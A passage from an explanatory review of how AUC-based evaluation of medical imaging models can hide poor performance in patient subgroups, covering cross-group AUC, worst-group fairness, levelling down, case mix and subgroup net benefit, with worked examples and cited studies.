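$$\frac{1 + p - q}{2}.$$

In the example, date of birth alone would give an AUC of (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90. The model's use of the images adds less than 0.02 to that.

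This example depends on a large difference in prevalence between the two groups. If 5% of all patients had the disease, about 32% of the older group would have it and 0.6% of the younger group. Age bands in imaging datasets rarely differ so much. In Franco and colleagues' data, prevalence was 28.5% among the youngest patients and 45.6% among the oldest. With two bands of equal size and those prevalences, a score based on the band alone would have an AUC of only 0.59.

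Disease prevalence can differ widely between hospitals' datasets. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions together, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

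Ranking the X-rays by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The formula above gives nearly the same figure, since Mount Sinai had about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. If the test set had the same mix, roughly a quarter of the pairs were within one hospital, and the network must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly to reach an AUC of 0.931.

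A network can use the hospital in this way only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions. They also created sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying the rate at each institution. When the rate was about ten times higher at one institution than at the other, the AUC on new X-rays from both was higher than with equal rates, but the AUC on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, did not improve. This is good evidence that part of the higher pooled AUC came from recognising the hospital, although Zech and colleagues caution that they could not assess every other difference between the sites.

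The decomposition also applies to groups that nobody recorded, such as patients with a collapsed lung who already have a chest drain. A model that detects the drain can rank these patients above healthy ones without recognising the disease.

Using age or hospital is sometimes reasonable. Older people have more disease, so a score that takes age into account can be a better estimate of risk. But a doctor already knows the patient's age and hospital, and wants the model to provide information from the image. For that, the subgroup AUC of 0.70 seems a much better guide than the pooled AUC of 0.92.

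### Why subgroup AUCs do not average to the pooled AUC

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its value for the whole population is a weighted average of its values in the subgroups. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), a paper on comparing medical treatments, gives the risk difference as an example. Sensitivity is also collapsible. If a model detects disease in 90% of diseased men and 60% of diseased women, and men are three quarters of the diseased patients, pooled sensitivity is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%. The pooled figure lies between 60% and 90% whatever the mix of patients.

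AUC is non-collapsible, so the pooled AUC need not be an average of the subgroup AUCs. In the age example, the pooled AUC is 0.92 even though both groups have an AUC of 0.70. This is possible because AUC is calculated from pairs of patients. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that AUC cannot be calculated for a single observation. The pooled AUC includes pairs whose members come from different groups, but the subgroup AUCs leave those pairs out.

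The pooled AUC can also be lower than every subgroup AUC. Suppose two groups have equal size and equal prevalence, each has an AUC of 0.90, and one group's scores are again two standard deviations higher. Diseased images from the high-scoring group outrank healthy images from the other group 99.7% of the time, but diseased images from the low-scoring group outrank healthy images from the high-scoring group only 45% of the time. The average over the cross-group pairs is 0.72, so the pooled AUC is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.81. The shift in scores lowers the pooled AUC when prevalence is equal, but raises it when the group with higher scores also has more disease, as in the age example.

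A pooled AUC sets no useful lower limit on the worst-group AUC. Readers also cannot check a paper's pooled AUC by averaging its subgroup AUCs, because the pooled figure depends in part on how the model ranks positive cases from one group against negative cases from another, which few papers report.

The effect also occurs outside medicine. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) uses AUC to measure how well a map coordinate separates areas with many points from areas with few. In one invented map, the AUC is 0.73 overall but 0.47 and 0.50 in the two halves, so the coordinate does no better than chance within either half. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole dataset disappears or reverses in its parts.

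In the same paper, distance to the nearest fault line had an AUC of 0.89 across a whole region but only 0.79 among places within 20 km of a fault, because those places were more alike. Patients within an age band are also more alike than patients overall, so a model that uses age will tend to have lower AUCs within bands than across all patients. A subgroup AUC below the pooled AUC is therefore not enough to show that the model treats the group worse. Comparing the group with other groups is more informative.

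### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou proposed measuring the cross-group pairs directly. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is $\mathrm{AUC}(g,h)$ from the decomposition, where $g$ and $h$ are different groups. The order of the groups matters, so the xAUC for diseased women against healthy men is not the same as the xAUC for diseased men against healthy women. With two groups, the two subgroup AUCs, the two xAUCs and the groups' shares of the images together determine the pooled AUC exactly.

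The xAUC shows whether scores are comparable across groups. Adding 0.2 to every woman's score doesn't change how women rank against each other, so the women's AUC stays the same. But it moves both diseased and healthy women up relative to men, which changes both xAUCs. This matters when patients from different groups share a waiting list or threshold, because a group whose scores are too low will have more missed diagnoses at that threshold even if its AUC is excellent.

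Equal AUCs and equal xAUCs are separate requirements, and *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020) lists them as such among the fairness conditions that a developer could build into training. The two worked examples each meet one and fail the other:

| | AUC gap | xAUCs | Difference between xAUCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group with a low AUC | 0.30 | 0.78 and 0.78 | 0 |
| Older and younger patients | 0 | 0.97 and 0.19 | 0.79 |

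An xAUC of 0.19 means a younger patient with the disease scores below a healthy older patient 81% of the time. These pairs make up only 1% of the total, so they barely affect the pooled AUC, and neither subgroup AUC includes them.

Kallus and Zhou found a milder version of this in real medical data. They trained a simple model on seven measurements from the Framingham Heart Study to predict coronary heart disease over ten years. The AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. The xAUC was 0.795 for men who developed the disease against women who did not, and 0.737 for women who developed it against men who did not. The standard errors were 0.013 and 0.020, so the difference is suggestive but not large. Still, if a clinic gave preventive care to the people with the highest scores, women who needed it would rank below men who did not more often than men who needed it would rank below women who did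 not.

One study used data collected around COMPAS, a risk tool for US courts, to build a score for whether a defendant would avoid reoffending. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for White defendants, so White defendants were the worst group by AUC. But the score ranked Black defendants who did not reoffend as safer than White defendants who reoffended only 60% of the time, while it ranked White defendants who did not reoffend as safer than Black defendants who reoffended 81% of the time. A training method that aims directly at good ranking gave almost the same cross-group figures, called xAUCs. The company behind COMPAS had defended it partly by pointing to similar AUCs for the two races, while the news organisation ProPublica had criticised its unequal error rates, and both claims can be true of the same score.

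An unequal xAUC is harder to interpret. Men tend to develop coronary disease earlier than women, so a score that estimated everyone's risk correctly would still be higher for men on average, and the xAUCs would probably differ. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling such a difference unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should be equally likely to be misranked, even if their groups have different rates of disease. An xAUC difference is best read as a reason to look at the score distributions, not as proof of a fault.

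A gap between the xAUCs can be much easier to remove than a low subgroup AUC. Kallus and Zhou applied a smooth, order-preserving change to one group's scores, chosen to make the xAUCs as equal as possible. For heart disease, the xAUCs became 0.761 and 0.758, and the pooled AUC went from 0.771 to 0.772. In the COMPAS data, the pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. They present this as an illustration and doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate. The adjustment would also require knowing each person's group. Only a better model can raise a subgroup AUC, because an order-preserving change leaves the ranking within the group as it was.

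### Which errors a low cross-group AUC points to

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes two AUCs that compare each group with everyone else, for a model that detects abusive online comments. For medical images, the first would compare the group's diseased images with everyone else's healthy images. A low value suggests missed diagnoses in the group, because its diseased images score too low. The second would compare the group's healthy images with everyone else's diseased images, and a low value suggests false alarms in the group.

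The minority group with an AUC of 0.60 shows why this is useful. In the worked example, its diseased images scored too low and its healthy images too high by the same amount. The table adds two other ways to get an AUC of 0.60, one in which only the diseased images are out of line with the majority's and one in which only the healthy images are:

| What is wrong in the minority | Minority AUC | Minority diseased against majority healthy | Majority diseased against minority healthy | Pooled AUC |
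|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of image | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.875 |
| Diseased images score too low | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.870 |
| Healthy images score too high | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.870 |

The last two models have the same pooled AUC and the same worst-group AUC, but one would tend to miss disease in the minority group and the other to flag healthy people in that group for unnecessary tests.

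Cross-group AUCs can also use data from groups too small for an AUC of their own. In HAM10000, for example, patients under 20 have only one malignant image, but an evaluator can still compare their benign images with malignant images from older patients. This would at least show whether the model tends to raise false alarms in the younger patients.

The cross-group AUCs don't replace the subgroup AUC. Borkan and colleagues simulate a model that mixes up positive and negative cases within one group but still ranks both correctly against cases from outside it. Both cross-group AUCs stay high, and only the subgroup AUC falls. In another simulation, one group's scores are slightly too high, but every positive case still outranks every negative one, so the AUCs don't change. Borkan and colleagues detect this shift by comparing the group's positive cases with positive cases from outside it. If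 the scores are on the same scale, a positive case from the group should outrank one from outside it half the time.

### One number per group

When cross-group pairs are included, two groups have four AUCs and five age bands have 25. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reduces these to one value per group. This group-level AUC, or gAUC, is the share of correctly ranked pairs among those with at least one person from the group.

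In the small-group example, pairs within the minority make up 1% of all pairs, and cross-group pairs make up 18%. The minority's gAUC is therefore (1 × 0.60 + 18 × 0.78)/19 = 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the majority. This shows that the minority is worse off, but it makes the problem look much smaller than the subgroup AUC of 0.60 does.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on PREVENT, an equation that estimates the risk of heart attack and stroke from a patient's age, blood pressure and other health data. Their test set had 166,088 US patients, of whom 2,934 had such an event. Several groups with similar AUCs had quite different gAUCs:

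| Group | Subgroup AUC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 |

By subgroup AUC, Asian patients had the best result of the three races. By gAUC they had the worst.

Patients with public insurance show the opposite problem. Their subgroup AUC of 0.676 is the lowest in the table, and their gAUC of 0.825 is the highest. Age may partly explain this. Public insurance in the US includes Medicare, which covers most people aged 65 and over, and PREVENT assigns higher risks to older people. The equation may rank these patients well against younger, privately insured ones but poorly against each other. If so, someone who looked only at the gAUC would overlook the group with the weakest ranking.

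These numbers also warrant caution because Wang and colleagues got different results from a version of the measure that accounts for when each event happened. In that version, Asian patients had the highest value of the three races (0.840), and public insurance had a much lower value (0.630) than private insurance (0.816). They call the two sets of results "related but not identical", but the order of the races is nearly reversed, even though the patients and the risk equation are the same. Until someone explains the reversal, the study is better evidence that gAUC and subgroup AUC can disagree than evidence of which patients PREVENT performs poorly for.

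A more basic limitation of the gAUC is that it ignores the direction of the cross-group pairs, which Wang and colleagues regard as a useful simplification. In the age example, both groups have a gAUC of 0.94, even higher than the pooled AUC. Both values include the many easy pairs of a diseased older patient and a healthy younger one, which outweigh the pairs in which a diseased younger patient ranks below a healthy older one.

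Kallus and Zhou offer an alternative that keeps the direction. They use two numbers per group instead of one. The first compares the group's diseased members with all healthy people, and the second compares its healthy members with all diseased people. In the age example, the first number is 0.65 for younger patients and 0.95 for older patients, which makes the problem clear. The average of these values, weighted by each group's share of the diseased images, is the pooled AUC: 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.92.

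## Why judge a model by its worst group

Suppose a hospital can choose between three models. Group A makes up 90% of its patients and group B the other 10%.

| Model | AUC, group A | AUC, group B | Average, weighted by group size | AUC gap | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

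Model 1 is the best choice for average performance, model 2 for equal performance, and model 3 for the worst-served group's performance. Much of the early work on fairness in medical AI aimed for equal performance. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) questioned whether that is the right goal in medicine. Someone might doubt it because model 3 is better than model 2 for both groups.

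### From Rawls to a formula

The third goal comes from the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle allows inequalities in income, wealth and positions of power only if they are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, his main argument for this principle was reciprocity, meaning that people who are better off never gain at the expense of those who are worse off.

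Rawls's arguments don't automatically apply to a chest X-ray model, because he was writing about economic institutions. He used "least advantaged" to mean the lowest income class, and he left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles.

Rawls came to think that the difference principle needed more support than the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule makes sense when every other option risks an outcome nobody could accept, but much less sense when several options are tolerable. The case for focusing on the worst group likewise seems strong when two models have worst-group AUCs of 0.55 and 0.80, and weak when they have 0.90 and 0.91.

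Computer scientists turned the idea into a goal for training. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, proposed it for classifiers, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, developed algorithms with proofs that they reach it under certain conditions. If $\varepsilon_g(h)$ is the average error of model $h$ in group $g$, and $H$ is the set of models a developer could train, the minimax fair model is

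$$h^* = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\min}\ \max_{g \in G}\ \varepsilon_g(h).$$

In words, find each model's largest group error, then choose the model for which that error is smallest. With AUC, where higher is better, the formula becomes

$$h^* = \underset{h \in H}{\arg\max}\ \min_{g \in G}\ \mathrm{AUC}_g(h).$$

Nobody can check every possible model, which is why Zong and colleagues only ask which of two models has the higher minimum.

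A minimax model is at least as good for every group as any available model whose error is the same in every group. Suppose an available model has error $e$ in every group. A minimax model makes the largest group error as small as possible, so none of its group errors can exceed $e$. The argument uses only one number per group, so it works for AUC too.

Martinez and colleagues add that a policymaker who insists on equality can start from the minimax model and make it worse for the better-served groups until all the errors match. No other equal-error model would be better for any group. Diana and colleagues compared the two goals on the COMPAS data about US defendants, grouped by race and sex. The minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325, while a method that equalised errors gave every group an error of 0.38 to 0.39.

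Under the minimax formula, a model can get worse for a well-served group without changing the largest error, as long as that group doesn't become the worst. Martinez and colleagues prevent this by also requiring Pareto efficiency, which means that no available model is better for one group without being worse for another. They call this "no unnecessary harm".

### Diagnosis and rationing

Zong and colleagues argue that the right goal depends on what the model is for. If a hospital uses a model to allocate scarce intensive care beds, underestimating how ill one group is will shift beds to other groups, so equal performance across groups matters a great deal.

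A correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from anyone else, so making a model worse for men to match its performance for women would harm men without helping women. Zong and colleagues say this would violate the medical ethics principles of doing good and avoiding harm. They consider max-min fairness the better goal for diagnosis, although they also report the AUC gap.

The distinction seems right, but many real uses fall between the two. A positive result often leads to a CT scan, a biopsy or a specialist appointment, which can be scarce. If a clinic uses a model's scores to order its waiting list, patients compete even though the model's task is diagnosis.

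Improving a model for one group can also make it worse for another, because the same weights have to work for everyone. Martinez and colleagues show that, in theory, this conflict disappears when the input reveals a patient's group, because a flexible enough model with unlimited data could then learn the best rule for each group. Chest X-rays reveal a lot about age and sex. In *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026), a network recognised a patient's sex from an X-ray with an AUC of 0.997, and whether the patient was 60 or older with an AUC of 0.94. Real training data are limited, though, so improving performance for a small group may still reduce it for the others.

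### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. Derek Parfit (1991), in *Equality or priority*, used it as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view were true, a world where everyone is equally badly off would be better in one respect than one where some people are better off.

Some egalitarians answer that equality is only one value among several, and that levelling down always makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that the objection still applies, because these egalitarians must still say that levelling down is an improvement in one way. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends egalitarianism, arguing that the objection is less devastating than many philosophers believe.

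A hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even the moderate egalitarians would reject a diagnostic model that is worse for some patients and better for none. But an evaluator who ranks models only by their AUC gap could choose such a model.

Solomon and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen. They tried several ways of reducing bias on ChestX-ray14, using two age groups split at 60. Two of the methods used a "neutraliser", a network that edits X-rays to remove signs of age or sex before the disease model trains on them. One neutraliser had a convolutional encoder (CNN) and the other a vision transformer (ViT), a newer kind of network. Balanced sampling evens out the training data, Mixup blends images from different groups, and Manifold-Mixup blends the network's internal features instead. These are the results by age, as medians over 15 labels:

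| Method | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 |
| Original model | 0.731 | 0.052 |
| ViT neutraliser | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| Manifold-Mixup | 0.638 | 0.043 |
| Mixup | 0.609 | 0.026 |
| CNN neutraliser | 0.490 | 0.019 |

The CNN neutraliser has the smallest gap but also by far the lowest worst-group AUC. Its AUC averaged over all labels was 0.503, compared with 0.802 for the original model. The gap is small because the model was no better than guessing, which works equally badly in every group. Mixup is a less extreme case that would be easier to miss. It halved the gap but lowered worst-group AUC by 0.12.

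It would be unfair to judge neutralisers in general by these numbers. Hu and colleagues, who developed the CNN version, had reported a worst-group AUC of 0.765 and a gap of 0.022 for it, which would make it better than the original model on both measures. Solomon and colleagues' retrained version failed, and even left the signs of sex in the images almost intact. The gap alone would not reveal this failure, because the retrained version's 0.019 looks as good as the 0.022 Hu and colleagues reported. Levelling down can also happen when a method works as intended. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that enforcing equal error rates on chest X-rays made performance worse for all groups.

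### What the minimum ignores

Worst-group AUC doesn't reflect the size of the worst group or the model's performance on everyone else. If max-min fairness is taken literally, raising the worst group's AUC from 0.700 to 0.701 is an improvement, even if that group is only 1% of patients and everyone else's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

Martinez and colleagues give a real example of a large trade-off. They predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. These are the accuracies:

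| Training | All patients | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Balanced groups | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |

The worst group under standard training almost certainly consisted of patients who died. Its low accuracy would then mean that the model missed about four in five of those deaths, so 89.5% overstated how well the model performed. Switching from standard to balanced training looks well worth it. Switching from balanced to minimax training is harder to judge, because it gains 5.8 points for the worst group but loses 3.2 points over all patients.

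One reply to the objection about group size is that a missed cancer is just as bad for a patient from a small group. Pooled AUC already gives small groups very little weight, so reporting it alongside worst-group AUC addresses both concerns.

For choosing a model, Diana and colleagues offer a compromise. They set a limit $\gamma$ on the error in any group and minimise the overall error within that limit:

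$$\min_{h}\ \varepsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varepsilon_g(h) \le \gamma \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

Slightly relaxing the limit on the worst group's error rate can reduce overall error a lot. In the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Forcing that rate to zero in every group raised the overall error to 0.44, but a limit of 0.05 gave 0.39. The equivalent with AUC would be to require a minimum of, say, 0.80 in every group and then pick the model with the highest pooled AUC. Choosing the minimum is a value judgement, but this method makes it explicit.

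Parfit's own alternative to equality, the Priority View, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An evaluator could apply this by averaging the subgroup AUCs with extra weight on the lowest ones. This average would take all groups into account, but people would have to agree on the weights, and the result would be harder to interpret than a minimum.

### When the worst group gains and the gap grows

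Suppose a new model raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.78 for women and from 0.85 to 0.92 for men. The worst-group AUC has improved, but the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.14. Someone who cares mainly about equality might call the new model less fair.

For diagnosis, the wider gap is a weak reason to keep the old model, which was worse for both sexes. But the gap suggests that the developers improved something that mostly helps men, and that there may be room to do more for women. If the scores also determine places on a waiting list, the wider gap could do real harm.

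With two groups, narrowing the AUC gap rarely conflicts with raising the worst group's AUC. Martinez and colleagues note that among Pareto-efficient models, the one with the smallest gap also has the best worst-group performance. With three or more groups, these can be different models. Suppose the AUCs of three groups change from 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 to 0.85, 0.84 and 0.68. The gap between the best and worst groups shrinks from 0.20 to 0.17, but the worst group's AUC falls. Both models could be Pareto efficient because the middle group gained. Studies with several age bands or racial groups therefore need to state whether they aim to narrow the gap or raise the worst group's AUC.

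### Groups that are harder to diagnose

A low subgroup AUC may reflect the patients more than the model. Some diseases are harder to see in some people, and no model can extract information that the image doesn't contain. Martinez and colleagues split a group's error into two parts: first, the error that even the best possible model for that group would make, and second, the extra error that comes from using the model in question. Only better inputs, such as sharper images or an additional test, can reduce the first part.

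Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They analyse several ways in which data can differ between groups, and find that even the best possible predictor generally performs better for some groups than for others. More data and a better model would therefore not necessarily remove the gap.

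A low subgroup AUC doesn't always prove bias, because that group's images may be harder to classify. This is a much weaker objection to using worst-group AUC to compare models. When two models are tested on the same images, the difficulty is the same for both, so a higher minimum AUC still means a better result for the worst-served group.

Comparing models can also show that a group is easier to diagnose than it seems. In the pleural effusion study by Franco and colleagues, EVA-X had an AUC above 0.90 in every age group, while the other four classifiers did badly on patients aged 40 or younger. The problem was therefore mostly with those four models, rather than with the difficulty of detecting effusions in young people. If no model does well, the cause remains uncertain, since all of them may have learned from similarly poor data.

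### Differences in case mix

AUC also depends on how much patients within a group differ from each other. Suppose two groups each have a prevalence of 20%, and that a model knows every patient's true risk exactly:

| Group | Risk in the lower-risk half | Risk in the higher-risk half | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 5% | 35% | 0.73 |

In group 2, 87.5% of the people with the disease and 41% of those without it come from the higher-risk half, so the AUC is (1 + 0.875 − 0.41)/2 = 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.58 for group 1. The model is perfect for both groups, but group 1 has the lower AUC because its patients differ less in risk.

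Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, studied a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Its AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, although fewer than 5% of the patients in the study were Black. Ladhania and colleagues think the AUC was higher for Black patients because their predicted risk varied more. To test this, they matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients of similar age, health and pain levels, among other characteristics. The AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 with one match each and 0.89 with two, and the difference between Black and White patients was no longer statistically significant.

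Matching closed less than half of the gap, so Ladhania and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that patient characteristics are enough to explain much of the difference. Matching also discarded most of the White patients, which makes any remaining difference harder to detect. The model used health records and questionnaires instead of images, but AUC works the same way for images. A group with poor access to care may therefore have a high AUC if its patients range from healthy to very ill. The worst-group AUC would then be that of a different group, and nobody would look more closely at the one with poor access.

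They recommend a matched analysis whenever researchers compare AUCs between groups. Pfohl and colleagues instead propose weighting, which avoids discarding patients. The evaluator weights each patient in the test set by how typical their characteristics are of a particular group, calculates the model's performance over all patients with those weights, and compares the result with the group's actual performance. If the two are about the same, the difference in case mix explains the group's result.

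But a difference between groups may be unacceptable even when case mix explains it. Suppose a model does badly on X-rays from portable machines, and older patients have more of those. Weighting for the type of machine would remove the age difference from the results, but older patients would still get worse diagnoses. The developers could probably fix that by training on more portable X-rays. Pfohl and colleagues warn that controlling for case mix can hide a poorly fitted model. They tested their method on simulated and US census data. Medical images pose a further problem because severity and image quality are often missing from the records. Adjusted results should therefore accompany the ordinary subgroup AUCs rather than replace them.

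### Counting clinical consequences

Some of these problems arise because AUC measures ranking and not what happens to patients. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a measure that counts the consequences of each call. It builds on net benefit, a standard way to weigh true positives against false ones. In a group of $N$ patients with $TP$ true positives and $FP$ false positives at a threshold $t$,

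$$\mathrm{NB} = \frac{1}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right).$$

The threshold sets the exchange rate: at 10%, each false positive costs a ninth as much as a true positive gains.

Ordinary net benefit is unsuitable for comparing groups. If nobody receives treatment, it is zero in every group, although a group with more disease suffers more. Subgroup net benefit adds the share of patients without the disease, $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence. It also multiplies the net benefit by $\lambda$, the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully effective:

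$$\mathrm{sNB} = 1 - \pi + \frac{\lambda}{N}\left(TP - \frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right).$$

A value of 1 means that the disease places no burden on the group, and 0 means that everyone has it and goes untreated.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups of 1,000 people, the threshold is 10%, and treatment is half effective. In the first group, prevalence is 10%, so there are 80 true positives and 180 false positives. At this threshold, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive, so the subgroup net benefit is 0.90 + 0.5 × (80 − 20)/1,000 = 0.93. In the second group, prevalence is 20% and the subgroup net benefit is 0.87. The second group gains more from the model (0.07 compared with 0.03) but is still worse off because it had more disease to begin with.

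Unlike AUC, subgroup net benefit is collapsible, so choosing the best model for each group maximizes both the average net benefit and that of the worst-off group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that these goals conflict only when resources are limited, which supports the distinction between diagnosis and rationing.

They tested the measure on health records from UK Biobank, a large British research database. One model predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people, to decide who should join a lifestyle programme. The results are per 10,000 people, so a value of 9,380 is as good as having 9,380 people without diabetes and 620 with it untreated:

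| Ethnic group | No programme | Programme guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 48. Enrolling a random 5% of people narrowed it by 25 but left both groups worse off, because so many people received an intervention they didn't need. This is another case of levelling down, and here it shows up in the measure. A version of the model that ignored ethnicity underestimated risk among Asian people, and their subgroup net benefit was 32 lower than with the version that included ethnicity.

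The second model selected people for lung cancer screening. When only 3% of the population could have a scan, no option gave the best result both overall and for the most deprived fifth. Across the efficient options, the overall result varied by 0.8 per 10,000 and the result for the most deprived fifth by 4.2, so favouring that group worsened the overall result very little.

Subgroup net benefit is more useful than AUC when a hospital knows what it will do with a positive prediction. But it requires a threshold and an estimate of how well the treatment works, and developers of a general chest X-ray model may have neither. Prevalence can also dominate the result. Asian people had the lowest subgroup net benefit before anyone used a model and still had the lowest afterwards, even though they gained the most. The lowest value therefore identifies the group with the greatest burden of disease,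 which may not be the group that the model serves worst. An evaluator who wants to judge the model itself has to look at how much each group's value changes.

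## Studies that found weak groups by sex, age and skin type

Researchers have found groups with low AUCs on chest X-rays, brain scans, CT scans and skin photographs. The worst group differs from study to study, and some of the lowest AUCs come from only one or two patients with the disease.

### Sex

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to detect 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. They varied the share of training images that showed women from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points. Each data split had 48,568 images and equal numbers of male and female cases of each disease, so little else about the training data changed.

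Across 20 random splits, networks trained only on men had lower AUCs for women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. When one sex supplied 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than when it supplied half. Raising that share from 50% to 100% did not improve its AUC significantly. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and on a second dataset, CheXpert.

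The article charts these AUCs without stating the values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It also provides little evidence about ordinary chest X-ray models. Women supply 43.5% of the images in ChestX-ray14, and these results suggest that training on the whole dataset, which is close to balanced, should lower AUC for women only slightly.

In later work on brain scans, which sex had the lower AUC depended on the disease. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, trained a small neural network on measurements from MRI scans. Its AUC was higher for women in detecting Alzheimer's disease and higher for men in detecting schizophrenia. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* also reports better results for women.

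A more recent study shows how a pooled AUC can flatter a model for both sexes. Heart failure has two main forms. In HFrEF, the heart's main chamber pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat, and in HFpEF it pumps out at least 50%. The two need different treatment, and doctors normally use ultrasound to tell them apart. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs*, trained a network to do it from a chest X-ray, using 3,853 images from MIMIC-CXR. They also tried a second model that added the patient's age, sex, race and other illnesses, and trained on slightly distorted copies of the X-rays (augmentation). These are the results on the test set, with 95% confidence intervals for the first model:

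| Group | Test X-rays | AUC, X-ray only | AUC, X-ray and patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 347 | 0.627 (0.565–0.685) | 0.758 |
| Women | 195 | 0.595 (0.511–0.681) | 0.730 |
| Men | 152 | 0.577 (0.478–0.671) | 0.724 |
| Up to 65 | 109 | 0.731 (0.628–0.819) | 0.849 |
| 65–80 | 124 | 0.557 (0.446–0.655) | 0.656 |
| Over 80 | 114 | 0.594 (0.484–0.691) | 0.769 |
| Black | 50 | 0.736 (0.598–0.870) | 0.712 |
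| White | 243 | 0.612 (0.538–0.683) | 0.736 |

The first model's pooled AUC is higher than its AUC for either women or men. Women made up 62.5% of the patients with HFpEF and 38.8% of those with HFrEF, so a score based on sex alone would have an AUC of (1 + 0.625 − 0.388)/2 = 0.62, almost the same as the model's 0.627. The confidence interval for men includes 0.5, so the model may have been no better than guessing for them.

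### Age

The brain-scan network of Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos had a pooled AUC of 0.924 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.806 for schizophrenia and 0.572 for autism. The AUC was lower among people over 80 in the Alzheimer's data, over 35 in the schizophrenia data and under 20 in the autism data. None of these was the smallest age group in its dataset, so looking for the smallest groups would not have identified them.

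The three researchers then prepared the data more thoroughly, tuned the settings and combined several models. The pooled AUCs rose slightly, to 0.935, 0.811 and 0.631, and the differences between groups by sex, age, race or clinical study were no longer significant. They conclude that well-trained models need not be biased. As support for this, they cite earlier work on Alzheimer's scans, *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022).

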